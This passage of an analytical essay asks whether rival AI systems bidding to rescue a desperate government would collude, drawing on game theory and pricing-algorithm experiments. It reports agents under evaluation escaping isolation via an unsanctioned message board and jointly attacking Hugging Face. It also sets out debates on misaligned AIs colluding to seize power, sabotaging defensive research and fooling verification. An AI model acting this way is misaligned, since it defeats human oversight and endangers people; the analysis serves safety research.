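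| Single decisions, little observation | Systems answer separate questions without remembering earlier ones | The principal can take secret offers, but the winner needs a memory to run a campaign |
| No shared strategic knowledge | Training can leave out facts that a task doesn't require | Rescuers have to know about the war, and can probably guess who else is bidding |

The principal's best protection against collusion over terms is that a single low offer breaks it. The principal can also keep the offers secret, so that no rescuer knows whether another has undercut it. A government that prepares in peacetime can do more, such as buying separately trained systems and keeping them on separate networks.

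More participants don't always make collusion harder. In the 2022 exchange, one commenter pointed out that dictators keep their inner circles small because plotters can more easily gather enough supporters in a large one. Drexler answered that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among people, and that deliberately making AI systems different from one another could make them almost always fail to cooperate.

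Both points can be right, depending on how many participants a plot needs. Suppose each AI system has a 60% chance of joining, independently of the others. If a plot needs every system, it has a 22% chance of success with three systems and almost no chance with twenty-one. If it needs only a majority, its chance rises from 65% with three systems to 83% with twenty-one.

Collusion over terms usually works only if every system that could provide a good rescue takes part, so it gets harder as the number of those systems grows. But a coup might need only the systems that run the power grid and the air defences. A government that divides its armed forces among many AI systems may therefore get better terms without being any safer from a coup.

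### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

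The episode is a warning against relying on limits on communication between agents, because these agents found a channel they were not supposed to have. It also shows that large numbers don't prevent collusion if a plot can go ahead without everyone, since the attack happened even though some 500 agents stayed out of it.

The incident provides much less evidence about whether systems from competing developers would side with each other, because all of the agents belonged to OpenAI. According to METR, the main motive for the attack seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. That knowledge could presumably help all of the agents, whereas rescuers competing for a single contract can't all win it.

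A better test would use systems from different developers and offer a prize that only one could win. Experimenters could then see whether the systems held out against the person awarding it, and whether the result changed when the systems couldn't communicate. They would also have to distinguish cooperation against that person from ordinary helpfulness, since a language model may cooperate simply because its developer trained it to be agreeable.

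### Why not side with people?

A 2025 discussion more directly considered the choice between siding with people and siding with other AI systems. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reproduces an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin was responding to AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others that has one ending in which misaligned AI takes control of the world and kills nearly everyone. He thought the scenario underestimated how well people could defend themselves.

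In the comments, Kokotajlo said he imagined power concentrating in the AI systems of one American and one Chinese company. If those systems could make a deal, they could shut out the rest of the world. In this scenario, people would have no AI system on their side even if the two countries competed fiercely.

Lukas Finnveden, who writes about AI risk, made the general version of the claim in the comments on Kokotajlo's post. He thought that if there were several misaligned superintelligent systems and no aligned one, they would probably be willing and able to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Tom Davidson, who writes about AI takeovers, asked why they would collude with each other instead of with some group of people, since one AI faction could expose all the others and people could offer it a reward to do so.

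Finnveden favoured offering such deals but didn't think they would reliably prevent a takeover. He expected the systems to find a way to communicate with each other, and he doubted that people would credibly offer them a large share of all future resources. He also thought that, at some level of AI capability, people would probably be unable to tell which factions were misaligned.

Davidson replied that communication would at best put other AI systems on a par with people, because an AI system can talk to people too. That reply may underrate speed. Two AI systems could exchange thousands of proposals while a cabinet discussed one. If the principal offered A better terms for deserting B, B could improve its own offer many times before the cabinet met again.

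### What it would cost to break up a coalition

A commenter called GideonF suggested that people might outbid a coalition of AI systems. If three misaligned systems would divide the future equally, people could offer one of them 80% of it for help in defeating the other two. That system would get more than twice its one-third share in the coalition, but people would keep only 20%.

Whether the AI system should accept also depends on how likely each deal is to pay out. Let *q* be the chance that the three systems' takeover succeeds. Let *h* be the chance that the deal with people pays out, meaning that the people and their AI ally win and the people then keep their promise. Suppose that the system gets nothing if its chosen plan fails. If it values each extra bit of resources equally, it should accept a share *s* when

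*hs* > *q*/3.

Davidson pointed out that a system might have diminishing returns, with each extra bit of resources worth less to it than the last. People could then win it over with a small share. For instance, if the value of a share is proportional to its square root, the system should accept when *s* > (*q*/*h*)²/3. The table shows the smallest share that would be worth as much to the system as the takeover in each case.

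| Chance that the takeover succeeds | Equal value, 90% chance that the deal pays out | Diminishing returns, 90% chance | Equal value, 45% chance | Diminishing returns, 45% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 33% | 67% | No share is enough |
| 50% | 19% | 10% | 37% | 41% |
| 20% | 7% | 2% | 15% | 7% |
| 10% | 4% | 0.4% | 7% | 2% |

Good defences greatly reduce what people must offer in a deal, because an AI system has less reason to join a plot that will probably fail. Diminishing returns help people only if the deal is more likely to pay out than the takeover is to succeed. In the last column, the takeover is the safer choice, so diminishing returns make the system harder to win over. Finnveden accepted the point about diminishing returns but said he was worried about systems that want a lot of resources.

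The same reasoning applies to a rescue. If two rescuers both hold out for 100, each earns 45 on average. To win one over with an exclusive contract, the principal has to concede more than 55, which covers the rescuer's cost of 10 and the 45 it gives up. That is much less than 100 but much more than the 10 the principal would concede if the rescuers competed. But if a rescuer expects to gain 150 from its share of a takeover, the principal can't outbid the coalition, because the rescue is worth only 100 to the principal.

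### Whose promises are credible

Davidson thought that people could make more credible promises than AI systems planning a takeover, because people can use legal institutions that they are committed to upholding. The AI systems would intend to lie and break the law, so their fellow conspirators would have reason to doubt their word. He compared the conspiring systems to revolutionaries, who often turn on each other after they have destroyed the rule of law. But he was unsure, because superintelligent systems might have ways of binding themselves that people wouldn't know about or would refuse to use.

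Finnveden thought the systems would try to arrange the takeover so that each kept some bargaining power afterwards, rather than rely on each other's promises. For example, each might control factories or weapons that the others couldn't easily seize. He said he would consider a coordinated takeover meaningfully less likely if someone showed that such an arrangement was very difficult to achieve.

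Thane Ruthenis, another commenter on Kokotajlo's post, argued that people can't make a real deal with a superintelligent system, because they can't enforce it or check that the system will comply. The system would betray them when it no longer needed them. If they asked it for tools to verify its promises, it would sabotage those tools in ways they couldn't detect.

His objection is strongest when people have to trust the AI system after the deal, as they would if it were running their army. It is weaker when the system acts first and is rewarded later. Suppose a system shows investigators where a rival has hidden copies of itself. Once the investigators find the copies, they have what they wanted, and the system has to trust them to reward it.

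A principal facing ruin would find it hard to earn that trust. Its laws may not outlast the war, and even if it wins, a new government might disown a promise the old one made in desperation. A stable country could make Davidson's kind of offer far more credibly. Assets held for it by a neutral state might help the desperate principal offer money or computing time, but not lasting legal rights in its own country.

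### Telling who is lying

An informer's evidence is useful only if people can judge it. Davidson thought some evidence would be strong and easy to understand, such as proof that an AI system had tried to copy itself out of its developer's control. Experiments might also show that a system had known an answer and hidden it.

Finnveden expected such checks to fail eventually, for two reasons. Some facts are known only to the AI systems, and people can't check them independently. An argument can also be so long and complicated that people know it contains a mistake but can't find it. Davidson accepted that conspirators might choose only plans that a rival couldn't explain to people, but he noted that this would limit what the conspirators could do.

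AI systems could also collude by doing poor work. Abram Demski, another commenter, noted that people would depend on AI to develop the defensive technologies in Buterin's essay. If the best systems were all allied, they could fail to develop any technology that would stop a takeover, or build it badly.

Davidson thought people might catch them. A developer could ask its AI system for the fifty most promising lines of defensive research and have human experts write a separate list. If the experts came up with a great idea the system had missed, this would be some evidence that it was holding back, and the developer could train it to stop. He doubted developers would go to so much trouble.

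Kokotajlo was more pessimistic. He thought OpenAI would invest in and lobby for better corporate governance if its leaders cared a lot about preventing concentrations of power. But it can neglect this without proving bad intentions, because people disagree about what it ought to do. An AI system could likewise fund many impressive defensive projects and leave out the ones that would work. Finnveden answered that pressure from nearly all of a developer's employees would have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be different from the case he had been imagining, in which leaders trusted the system and a few junior employees didn't.

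A principal comparing two bids could miss this sort of collusion. Both rescuers might offer attractive terms and detailed plans that omitted the same safeguard. Comparing the plans wouldn't reveal the omission, so the principal would need advice from human experts or from systems with no stake in the contract. A government with days left might not have time to get that advice.

### Whether people would make the offer in time

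Even if people could prevent a takeover by credibly offering AI systems large shares of future resources, Finnveden put the chance that they would do so below 50%. He thought people would neglect many useful precautions. AI systems might also make mistakes in dealing with each other, but developers would keep making them more capable until the mistakes stopped.

Davidson came to agree that superintelligent systems would eventually be good at making useful deals and that people might not be. But he pointed out that only a few people would have to agree to a payment. Finnveden replied that a few people could hardly give AI systems legal rights that nobody would later reverse, or weapons they could use to defend their interests. If the systems wanted little, they might be satisfied with a large amount of bitcoin.

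These doubts are about societies that don't feel an urgent need to bargain. A ruler who expects to lose a war may be willing to offer an AI system almost anything, and may not need anyone else's approval. Such an offer is more likely to come in time, but it could be a bad one. The ruler might promise the system weapons to keep it from joining a coalition, and the weapons would make it more dangerous if it joined anyway.

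A government could also try to prevent a coalition by buying military AI from several companies. Finnveden thought that the United States might want to do this, so that different AI systems ran different units, but he warned that the systems might all be misaligned and collude. Kokotajlo didn't expect the United States to build up its forces in a way that would be safe if all of the leading developer's systems were misaligned. In his scenario, the country would be racing China and would already trust those systems, which would be extremely good at lobbying.

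A single aligned system could break the coalition's silence, but it might not be among the most capable. Kokotajlo feared that an aligned system six months behind its misaligned rivals would lose to them, and he expected alignment work to delay a system's developer by more than three months. Davidson thought a six-month gap mattered less, because a takeover would require physical infrastructure that takes years to build. His point is of little help to a principal whose capital may fall within weeks. If the aligned system's rescue is worth only 20 and costs 10, its presence guarantees the principal a gain of 10, however many better systems have agreed not to compete.

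## When collusion without agreement can hold over a single rescue

Yudkowsky expects rival AI systems to hold out together because they can predict each other. Ordinary companies lack that insight into each other, but they sometimes keep prices high without an agreement, a practice economists call tacit collusion. Each company expects that undercutting the others would start a price war and cost it more in later profits than it gained. Rescuers could keep the concession they demand high in the same way, but only if they had enough later business to lose.

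### How patient the rivals must be

Suppose *n* equally good rescuers compete for a new rescue every year, again worth 100 to the principal and costing 10 to provide. If they all hold out for 100, each earns 90/*n* a year on average. A rescuer that slightly undercuts the others earns almost 90 that year, but from then on everyone demands 10 and earns nothing. This threat is believable because once everyone else demands 10, no rescuer gains by asking for more.

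The discount factor *d* is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a profit next year is worth relative to the same profit now. Holding out every year is worth (90/*n*)(1 + *d* + *d*² + …), which equals 90/(*n*(1 − *d*)). Undercutting is worth 90, so holding out is at least as good if

*d* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

To sustain collusion, two rivals need a discount factor of at least 0.5, three need 0.67 and five need 0.8. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) explain that extra rivals make collusion harder because each company gets a smaller share of the collusive profit and has more business to take from the others by undercutting them.

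Rivals could meet this condition easily if only interest rates mattered. At 5% interest a year, *d* is about 0.95, which is enough for 21 rivals. But rescues may be rare. If one comes up every ten years and *d* is 0.9 a year, profit from the next rescue is worth only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the same profit today. Even two rivals would then undercut each other.

Collusion holds only if every rival is patient enough, as Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* for two sellers with different discount factors. A developer about to run out of money could therefore break the collusion for everyone. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that even patient companies could compete in every period as if it were the last, and that theory can't predict which outcome will occur.

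### When one prize dwarfs the rest

The calculation so far assumes that every rescue is the same size. A government fighting for survival may offer far more than any later customer. Suppose each later prize brings a fraction *f* of the profit from this one, year after year. Holding out now and later is worth

(90/*n*)(1 + *f* × *d*/(1 − *d*)),

and undercutting is still worth 90. Collusion therefore needs

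*f* × *d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *n* − 1.

At a discount factor of 0.9, *d*/(1 − *d*) is 9, so *f* must be at least 1/9 with two rivals and 4/9 with five. The table gives the smallest later prize, as a share of the profit from this rescue, that would sustain a concession of 100.

| Number of rivals | *d* = 0.8 | *d* = 0.9 | *d* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 11% | 5% |
| 3 | 50% | 22% | 11% |
| 5 | 100% | 44% | 21% |
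| 10 | 225% | 100% | 47% |

Only profit that depends on collusion counts here. If a developer would earn 20 a year from its patents even during a price war, its rivals can't threaten to take that 20 away.

Companies face a milder version of this temptation when business is unusually good. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) examines colluding companies whose demand rises and falls. In a boom, undercutting wins more business than usual, while the later punishment costs no more than at other times. The companies respond by colluding on a lower price, which makes undercutting less tempting.

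Rescuers could do the same. Suppose two rivals have a discount factor of 0.9 and expect later prizes to bring a combined profit of 5 a year. They can sustain a profit of at most 45 on this rescue, which means a concession of 55 rather than 100. If later prizes bring only 2 a year, the highest concession they can sustain is 28. With five rivals and a combined later profit of 5 a year, it is about 21.

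But they would have to find that exact level without discussing it. An earlier version of the paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), also considers companies that can choose only between the monopoly price and the competitive one. When demand is too high, their price drops to the competitive level. This two-price case seems the better guide to rescuers that have never dealt with each other, and it would bring the concession down to 10.

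The evidence from ordinary markets is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner found support for their theory in the behaviour of American railroads in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s, and in cement prices, which tended to move against the business cycle. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames* tested the theory on manufacturing industries and found little sign of price wars in booms or recessions. But prices did move more strongly against the cycle in industries with high profit margins, as the theory predicts. A rescue could also depart far more from normal business than any boom in these data.

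A misaligned system has an extra reason to undercut its rival, because winning also gives it a foothold. If the foothold is worth 60 to it, winning at a demand just below 100 brings it 150, compared with 90 for an honest system. With one rival and a discount factor of 0.9, a misaligned system would refrain from undercutting only if later prizes brought the pair at least about 17 a year, whereas 10 a year would be enough for an honest system.

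### Noticing that a rival has undercut

Rivals can punish undercutting only if they find out about it. *A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) treats detecting secret price cuts as the central problem of collusion. A company that secretly cuts its price will deny it or blame a disobedient employee, and it can disguise the cut as better service. Its rivals mostly have to infer the cut from lost customers, because "the man who murders the collusive price will receive the bequest of patronage".

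Losing a customer is little evidence that a rival undercut a company, since companies also lose customers by chance. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a dice game. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 but loses 20 may start to suspect the die, and a longer run of bad results would confirm the suspicion. If two rescuers both demand 100, each loses half the time. A rescuer that loses a single contest therefore has almost no evidence that its rival undercut it, unless it can see the rival's terms.

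In Keppo and colleagues' model, collusion is harder to sustain when rivals are less likely to detect undercutting. If all rescues are the same size and a rescuer's rival detects undercutting with probability ρ, the rescuer needs a discount factor of at least 1/(1 + ρ) to keep colluding. That minimum is 0.5 if detection is certain, 0.67 if the rival detects undercutting half the time, and 0.91 if it detects it one time in ten.

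Rivals that punish on weak evidence will sometimes punish a company that didn't cheat. In a model that Ivaldi and colleagues describe, two companies see only their own sales, and in some periods there are no customers. A company that sells nothing can't tell whether its rival undercut it. To deter cheating, the companies have to start a price war whenever one of them sells nothing, even though the cause is often a lack of customers. If there are no customers in more than half of all periods, collusion is impossible however much the companies value future profits. A rescuer could be similarly unsure whether a ruler had secretly hired its rival or made peace.

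Several of Stigler's predictions suggest that rescuers would struggle to collude:

- Collusion works better against many small buyers than against a few large ones. If a rival has a 1% chance of hearing about each price cut, a company that gives 100 customers a discount has a 63% chance of being found out. A government needs only one discount.
- Collusion is difficult when important buyers keep changing. Stigler's example is the construction of an office building, which the same customer may never repeat.
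- Collusion works best against buyers that report prices truthfully. Governments that open sealed bids in public give colluding companies an ideal way of catching a price-cutter.

A desperate government is a large buyer making a purchase it may never repeat, so to discourage collusion it mainly has to avoid publishing the terms. Keeping them secret might be easy in wartime if the concession is money or computing time. Power stations and robot factories would be much harder to hide, and rivals could use them to estimate what the government conceded.

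Stigler acknowledged that his data gave his theory fairly favourable but not strong support. In 1939, according to a study he quotes, very large steel customers got bigger discounts than small ones, often because mills bid against each other for their large orders. Across 53 American cities, newspaper advertising cost only about a tenth less where there were two evening papers than where there was one, after adjusting for circulation. So a second seller doesn't guarantee anything like the fall in price from 100 to 10 that undercutting produces in theory.

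### Large orders and strong winners

Buyers can make undercutting more tempting by placing larger, less frequent orders. Larger orders make each contract more valuable, and the longer gap between orders delays any punishment. Ivaldi and colleagues cite the US government's practice of buying vaccines in bulk to break up collusion. *A dynamic theory of countervailing power* (Snyder 1996) models a buyer that lets its orders pile up. The backlog forces the sellers to collude on a lower price, and if the buyer loses little enough by waiting, this limits collusion even among extremely patient sellers.

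A desperate principal can't wait, but it can avoid dividing the rescue into small contracts. If it held a new contest every month until the war ended, the rivals would have many chances to punish each other for undercutting and could sustain a higher concession. However, a single large contract gives one AI system a larger foothold for longer, and the principal can't dismiss a bad rescuer as soon as it could with monthly contracts.

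The winner might also become too strong for its rivals to punish. Ivaldi and colleagues note that collusion is unlikely in winner-take-all markets, where undercutting can secure a lasting lead. The concession alone could give the winner such a lead if it included weapons or most of a country's computing power.

Suppose there are two rivals, and let *B* be the value today of all the later business, as a multiple of the profit from this rescue. In the earlier notation, *B* is *f* × *d*/(1 − *d*). The winner has a chance *s* of becoming so strong that it gets all of the later business. If both hold out, each can expect half of everything, or (1 + *B*)/2. An undercutter can expect 1 + *sB*, because it wins this contract for certain but keeps the later business only if it becomes too strong to punish. Holding out is therefore better only if

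*B*(1 − 2*s*) ≥ 1.

If *s* is 25%, the rivals need twice as much later business as before. If it is 50% or more, no amount of later business will keep them from undercutting.

Rapid progress in AI also weakens collusion, because today's rivals may be obsolete by the next contest. If outsiders have a 30% chance each year of making both systems obsolete, a discount factor of 0.9 falls to an effective 0.63. Collusion between two rivals then requires later prizes worth 59% of this one instead of 11%. This applies more to an AI system bargaining for itself than to a developer, which could replace its obsolete system with a better one.

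An existing lead also makes collusion harder. Suppose the rivals compete for a rescue every year, and the better system's rescue is worth 100 while the other's is worth 70. The better system would earn 30 a year even in a price war, so the threat of one deters it less. If each system expects to win half the time under collusion, the better one needs a discount factor of at least 0.75 to keep colluding, compared with 0.5 when the systems are equal. If the weaker system's rescue is worth less than 55, the better system earns more from a price war than from sharing the contracts equally. But the principal would then concede more than 55 under an ultimatum even without collusion.

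### What would make collusion easier

In a large war, rescuers might expect another desperate principal to appear soon. If each rescue has a 90% chance of being followed by another of the same size, and we ignore interest, even ten rivals could sustain a concession of 100. But the contests would have to come one after another. If ten states chose their rescuers on the same day, one system could undercut its rivals in all ten contests before they could respond. And if the rivals knew which contest would be the last, they would have no reason to keep colluding in it. They would then have no future collusion to protect in the contest before it, and the same reasoning could end collusion in every earlier contest.

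Developers may also compete in other markets. Ivaldi and colleagues give the example of two companies that are the only sellers in one market and face a third in another. Three equal companies would normally need a discount factor of 0.67 to collude. The threat of a price war in the first market lets the two companies sustain collusion in the second at 0.6, provided they give the third a larger share of it. Similarly, two developers that together earned an extra 10 a year by keeping business subscriptions expensive could use the threat of losing that income to sustain a concession of 100 for a single rescue. An AI system that controls its own servers may have no other customers, in which case this kind of threat wouldn't work against it.

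Rivals can also retaliate in other ways. Shipping companies in one European case allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete against a particular rival. An undercutter gains 45 more than it would by holding out, so a believable threat to do it more than 45 of harm could deter it even without any later contracts. An AI system might threaten to expose its rival's secrets or attack its servers. But carrying out the threat after the only contest is over would probably leave the loser worse off, so the undercutter might not believe it.

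Rescuers who share the proceeds don't need to punish undercutting. Suppose a rescue costs 10 and two rescuers are bound to split whatever profit the winner makes. If both demand 100, each gets 45. If one demands 99 and wins, each gets 44.50, so neither gains by undercutting, even if they care nothing about the future. Stigler thought that when companies can check each other's output, the ideal way to enforce collusion is to fix market shares and have companies pay each other to correct any departure from them.

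A contract to split the proceeds would be explicit collusion, which antitrust law usually bans, and a winner with its own army could refuse to pay. Cross-ownership can produce part of the same effect without a new agreement. If two developers each owned 20% of the other, an undercutter would keep 72 of the 90 it won. At a discount factor of 0.9, later prizes each worth about 7% of this one would then be enough to prevent undercutting, compared with 11% if neither developer owned a share of the other.

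Rivals can also divide customers instead of money. Stigler thought assigning each buyer to a single seller was almost as effective as fixing market shares. Two rescuers might each serve their own group of allied states, or take opposite sides in the same war. Each principal would then have only one rescuer to deal with, even though either could have saved it.

### High demands without any threat

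Demands can also stay high because every seller follows the same habit. Suppose two AI systems have both learned from business textbooks to charge whatever their help is worth to the customer. Each asks a desperate principal for 100 without considering how its rival might respond. Their pricing doesn't depend on a discount factor above any threshold, so they would overcharge for a one-time rescue as readily as for a weekly order. Adding eight more systems with the same habit would not lower the demands.

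The high demands aren't a Nash equilibrium in a one-off contest. Either system could almost double its expected profit by asking for 99, so the demands last only until one of them notices this.

Secret offers and a single large contract help a principal against rivals that fear punishment, but they do nothing about a shared habit of not undercutting. A differently trained system might break that habit, and so might a direct counteroffer, such as promising the contract to the first system that accepts 60. A system that had never thought of undercutting would have no reason to refuse, while one that expected costly retaliation would. A government with time before the crisis could run an audit to test for punishment, making one system cut its price and watching how the others react.

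Keppo and colleagues found that language-model agents told to care only about immediate profit charged roughly the competitive price, while agents told to value future profit charged about 22% more. The higher prices therefore depended on the instructions, but the agents may not have been calculating the cost of retaliation, and Keppo and colleagues don't claim to have identified the mechanism. An instruction to think about the long term might lead a language model to avoid price wars because its training data describe them as ruinous. A system with that habit could demand too much for a single rescue even with no later contest in which anyone could punish it.

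## What pricing algorithms have done in experiments and markets

Companies already let software set many of their prices, and economists have tested whether such software learns to keep prices high without being told to. Most of their experiments use Q-learning, a simple method in which a program learns by trial and error which action works best in each situation. Future rescuers would probably be far more sophisticated, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that there is little evidence of widespread Q-learning even in ordinary pricing. Q-learning is still useful because researchers can see exactly what a program would do in every situation, so they can check whether the threat of punishment keeps prices high or whether the programs have merely settled into not undercutting each other.

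### How a Q-learning program sets prices

A Q-learning program keeps a table with one row for each situation it could face and one column for each price it could charge. Every cell contains an estimate of the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. In each period, the program takes four steps:

1. It finds the row for the current situation, such as the prices that it and its rival charged last time.
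2. It charges the price with the highest estimate in that row or, some of the time, a price picked at random.
3. It records its profit and the new situation.
4. It updates the cell it has just used and leaves all the others alone.

The update is a weighted average of the old estimate and the new evidence:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + *d* × best estimate in the next row).

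The learning rate, α, sets how much one new result counts, and *d* is the discount factor. Suppose α is 0.15, *d* is 0.95, a cell contains 5, the program earns 0.3, and the best estimate in the next row is 5.2. The new result implies a value of 0.3 + 0.95 × 5.2, or 5.24, so the estimate rises from 5 to about 5.04. Each result changes the estimate only slightly, and the program learns nothing about the prices it didn't charge.

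### Two, three and four sellers

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) put two such programs in a simulated market. Each sold a slightly different product that cost 1 to make. The competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93, and the programs could choose among 15 prices covering that range and a little beyond. They kept a record of only the previous period's prices, which gave 225 possible situations and a table of 3,375 cells to fill in, one for each price in each situation. They chose prices at random at first and did so less often over time. A session normally ended once neither program had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 periods.

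Calvano and colleagues measured the programs' profit gain, which is 0% if they earn the competitive profit and 100% if they earn a monopolist's profit. Across 1,000 sessions, the average was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. With three sellers and more exploration, it was close to 75%. In older laboratory experiments, people often colluded tacitly in pairs but rarely in threes and almost never in larger groups, although more recent experiments have had mixed results.

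If rescuers achieved the same profit gains in the running example, the principal would concede about 87 with two rescuers competing, 68 with three and 60 with four, instead of 10. A rescue has only one winner, whereas some customers in the main simulation still bought the more expensive product. That difference may not matter much, because the profit gain was still above 77% when the products were identical.

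Random entry and exit by one seller hindered collusion more. The average profit gain fell below 60%, and undercutting was profitable in a sizeable share of cases.

To find out why the programs didn't undercut each other, Calvano and colleagues forced one program in each pair that had finished learning to cut its price for a single period. The other program then cut its price too. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other program's price fell to about 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program forced to cut its price lost more in later profit than it had gained at first.

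This looks like the punishment that theories of tacit collusion require. The programs also colluded less when they put less weight on the future, as those theories predict. At a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain was only 16%, and the limited choice of prices could account for most of that.

### Too slow for one crisis

With typical settings, the programs took about 850,000 periods to settle on a strategy, or about eight years at five minutes per period. Profits began to rise long before then, but a one-time crisis gives rescuers only one period, so they can use only what they learned beforehand.

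Pricing programs could learn in simulation, where a whole session takes a few seconds of computing time, but they would then meet a different rival from the one they trained against. Calvano and colleagues tested the effect of a new rival by matching programs from different sessions. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time, which is still far more than one period.

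Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, ran a version of this test that is closer to a single rescue. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same simulated market, switched off learning, and paired each program with one it had not trained with. Programs that had trained together charged prices 67% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. The new pairs charged prices only 13% of the way, and 7% of them charged less than the competitive price.

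The table converts these results into concessions in the running example. The measures differ slightly because Calvano and colleagues compared profits, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compared prices.

| Sellers | Source | Distance from the competitive to the monopoly level | Equivalent concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two that trained together | Calvano and colleagues | 85% | 87 |
| Two strangers, at first | Calvano and colleagues | 20% | 28 |
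| Two that trained together, learning off | Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | 67% | 70 |
| Two strangers, learning off | Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | 13% | 22 |

Two rescuers from different developers would normally not have encountered each other before, so 22 or 28 is a better guide than 87. However, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe an experiment by Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn in which programs that could see only their own last price kept colluding when paired with new partners. Because these programs could not see their rival's price, their collusion did not depend on a particular partner.

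### Punishment or poor learning

*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) relays the argument that high prices harm customers regardless of how an algorithm arrived at them. But the cause matters in a single rescue, because a habit of not undercutting rivals could persist even when there is no later contest, while fear of punishment should not.

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that Calvano and colleagues later called collusion genuine if punishment sustains it and spurious if the programs fail to discover that undercutting is profitable. They classed their own results as genuine, but several economists have disputed that.

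Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, cut the 15 prices down to two, the competitive price and the monopoly price, so that they could examine every possible strategy. Each program then has 16 possible strategies, and only two of them can form a collusive equilibrium. A program using "grim trigger" charges the high price until either seller charges the low one, and then charges the low price forever. A program using "win-stay, lose-shift" charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price last time, and the low price otherwise.

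In 1,000 simulations, both programs settled on win-stay, lose-shift 41% of the time, on grim trigger 2.4% of the time, and on always charging the competitive price 3.6% of the time. The remaining 53% ended with strategies that were not an equilibrium, though prices may have been high.

The two-price version also helps explain why learning is so slow. While the programs still choose many prices at random, a rival's next price depends too little on a program's last price for punishment to work. With den Boer and colleagues' settings, the win-stay, lose-shift strategy becomes an equilibrium only after 12,308 periods, when the programs choose at random less than 29% of the time. Even then, a pair stuck at the low price can usually leave it only if both programs happen to try the high price in the same period. The probability of that is about 2% when the equilibrium first appears and below 0.01%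 by period 40,000.

*Artificial Collusion*, published online in revised form by *Management Science* in June 2026, concludes that Q-learning programs can learn collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the company's objective. At a discount factor of 0.95 per period, profit earned 100 periods from now is worth 0.6% of the same profit today, so collusion that starts thousands of periods later is worth practically nothing. In the experiments, competitors also start the same program at the same moment with the same settings, although the first alternative pricing rule that den Boer and colleagues tried did better. They think companies would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to coordinate so closely.

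Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested the evidence of punishment. They repeated the forced price cut and got the same pattern, but a forced price increase also made the rival cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. In 914 pairs, the programs returned to the same prices from every possible starting point, so their return to those prices after a cut doesn't show that the rival was punishing it.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched the programs with a scripted competitor that kept its price high until its rival undercut it, then punished the rival forever. Within four periods, 77% of the programs had undercut it. They also calculated the most profitable way to deviate against each program's usual partner. A price cut lasting one period lost money in 92% of pairs, but the best longer plan, which the programs had never tried, raised profits by 17.5% on average.

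Some evidence supports Calvano and colleagues. After a small forced price cut, both programs cut their prices further before raising them again, which is hard to explain if they were simply drifting back to their earlier prices. In about half of the sessions, each program was also playing a best response to the other at the prices they actually charged. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two sets of results are compatible because, as they read it, the best-response check allows only one change at a time, while their own check allows a whole plan. Their criticism seems convincing for simple programs, because a threat that fails to deter the most profitable form of undercutting isn't what keeps prices high.

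*Learning to Charge More* reports that Abada and Lambin (2023) blame the high prices on too little exploration. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* also cites a finding that Q-learning programs don't collude if they explore enough. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes changed the learning method instead, and den Boer and colleagues report that prices became competitive when the programs also considered what they would have earned at prices they hadn't charged.

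That calculation could be very easy for a rescuer. Suppose two systems have always demanded 100 and each has won half the contests. A simple learner has data only on demanding 100, which has earned it 45 on average. A system that also calculates the payoff from demanding 99 would find that it could have earned 89. Any rescuer able to plan a war could work this out without first trying the lower demand. It would then need some other reason not to undercut its rival, such as expecting the rival to predict its choice.

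Programs can also collude without any information that a rival exists. *Naive Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) shows this for simple learners that have no information about the game or about anyone else's actions. Identical programs may make the same choices at the same time. Each then gets results only for cases where both charge the same price, which makes high prices look best. Adding a little randomness may not prevent this. A principal therefore has reason to be wary of two rescuers built on copies of one model, even if their developers compete fiercely.

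### A theorem about what patient learners can sustain

Recent mathematical work shows that collusion by learning algorithms is possible under much more general conditions. A folk theorem is the result that, roughly, patient players in a repeated game can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them at least what it could guarantee itself alone. In *Algorithmic collusion and a folk theorem from learning with bounded rationality*, Cartea, Chang and colleagues (2026) prove such a theorem for players that learn as they play, in a way consistent with learning by algorithms. The players must be patient enough, remember enough of the past and be able to see each other's actions.

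Their theorem covers potential games, in which a single function tracks every player's gain from changing its own action. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) proves a folk theorem for repeated games in general and for several learning methods, including Q-learning.

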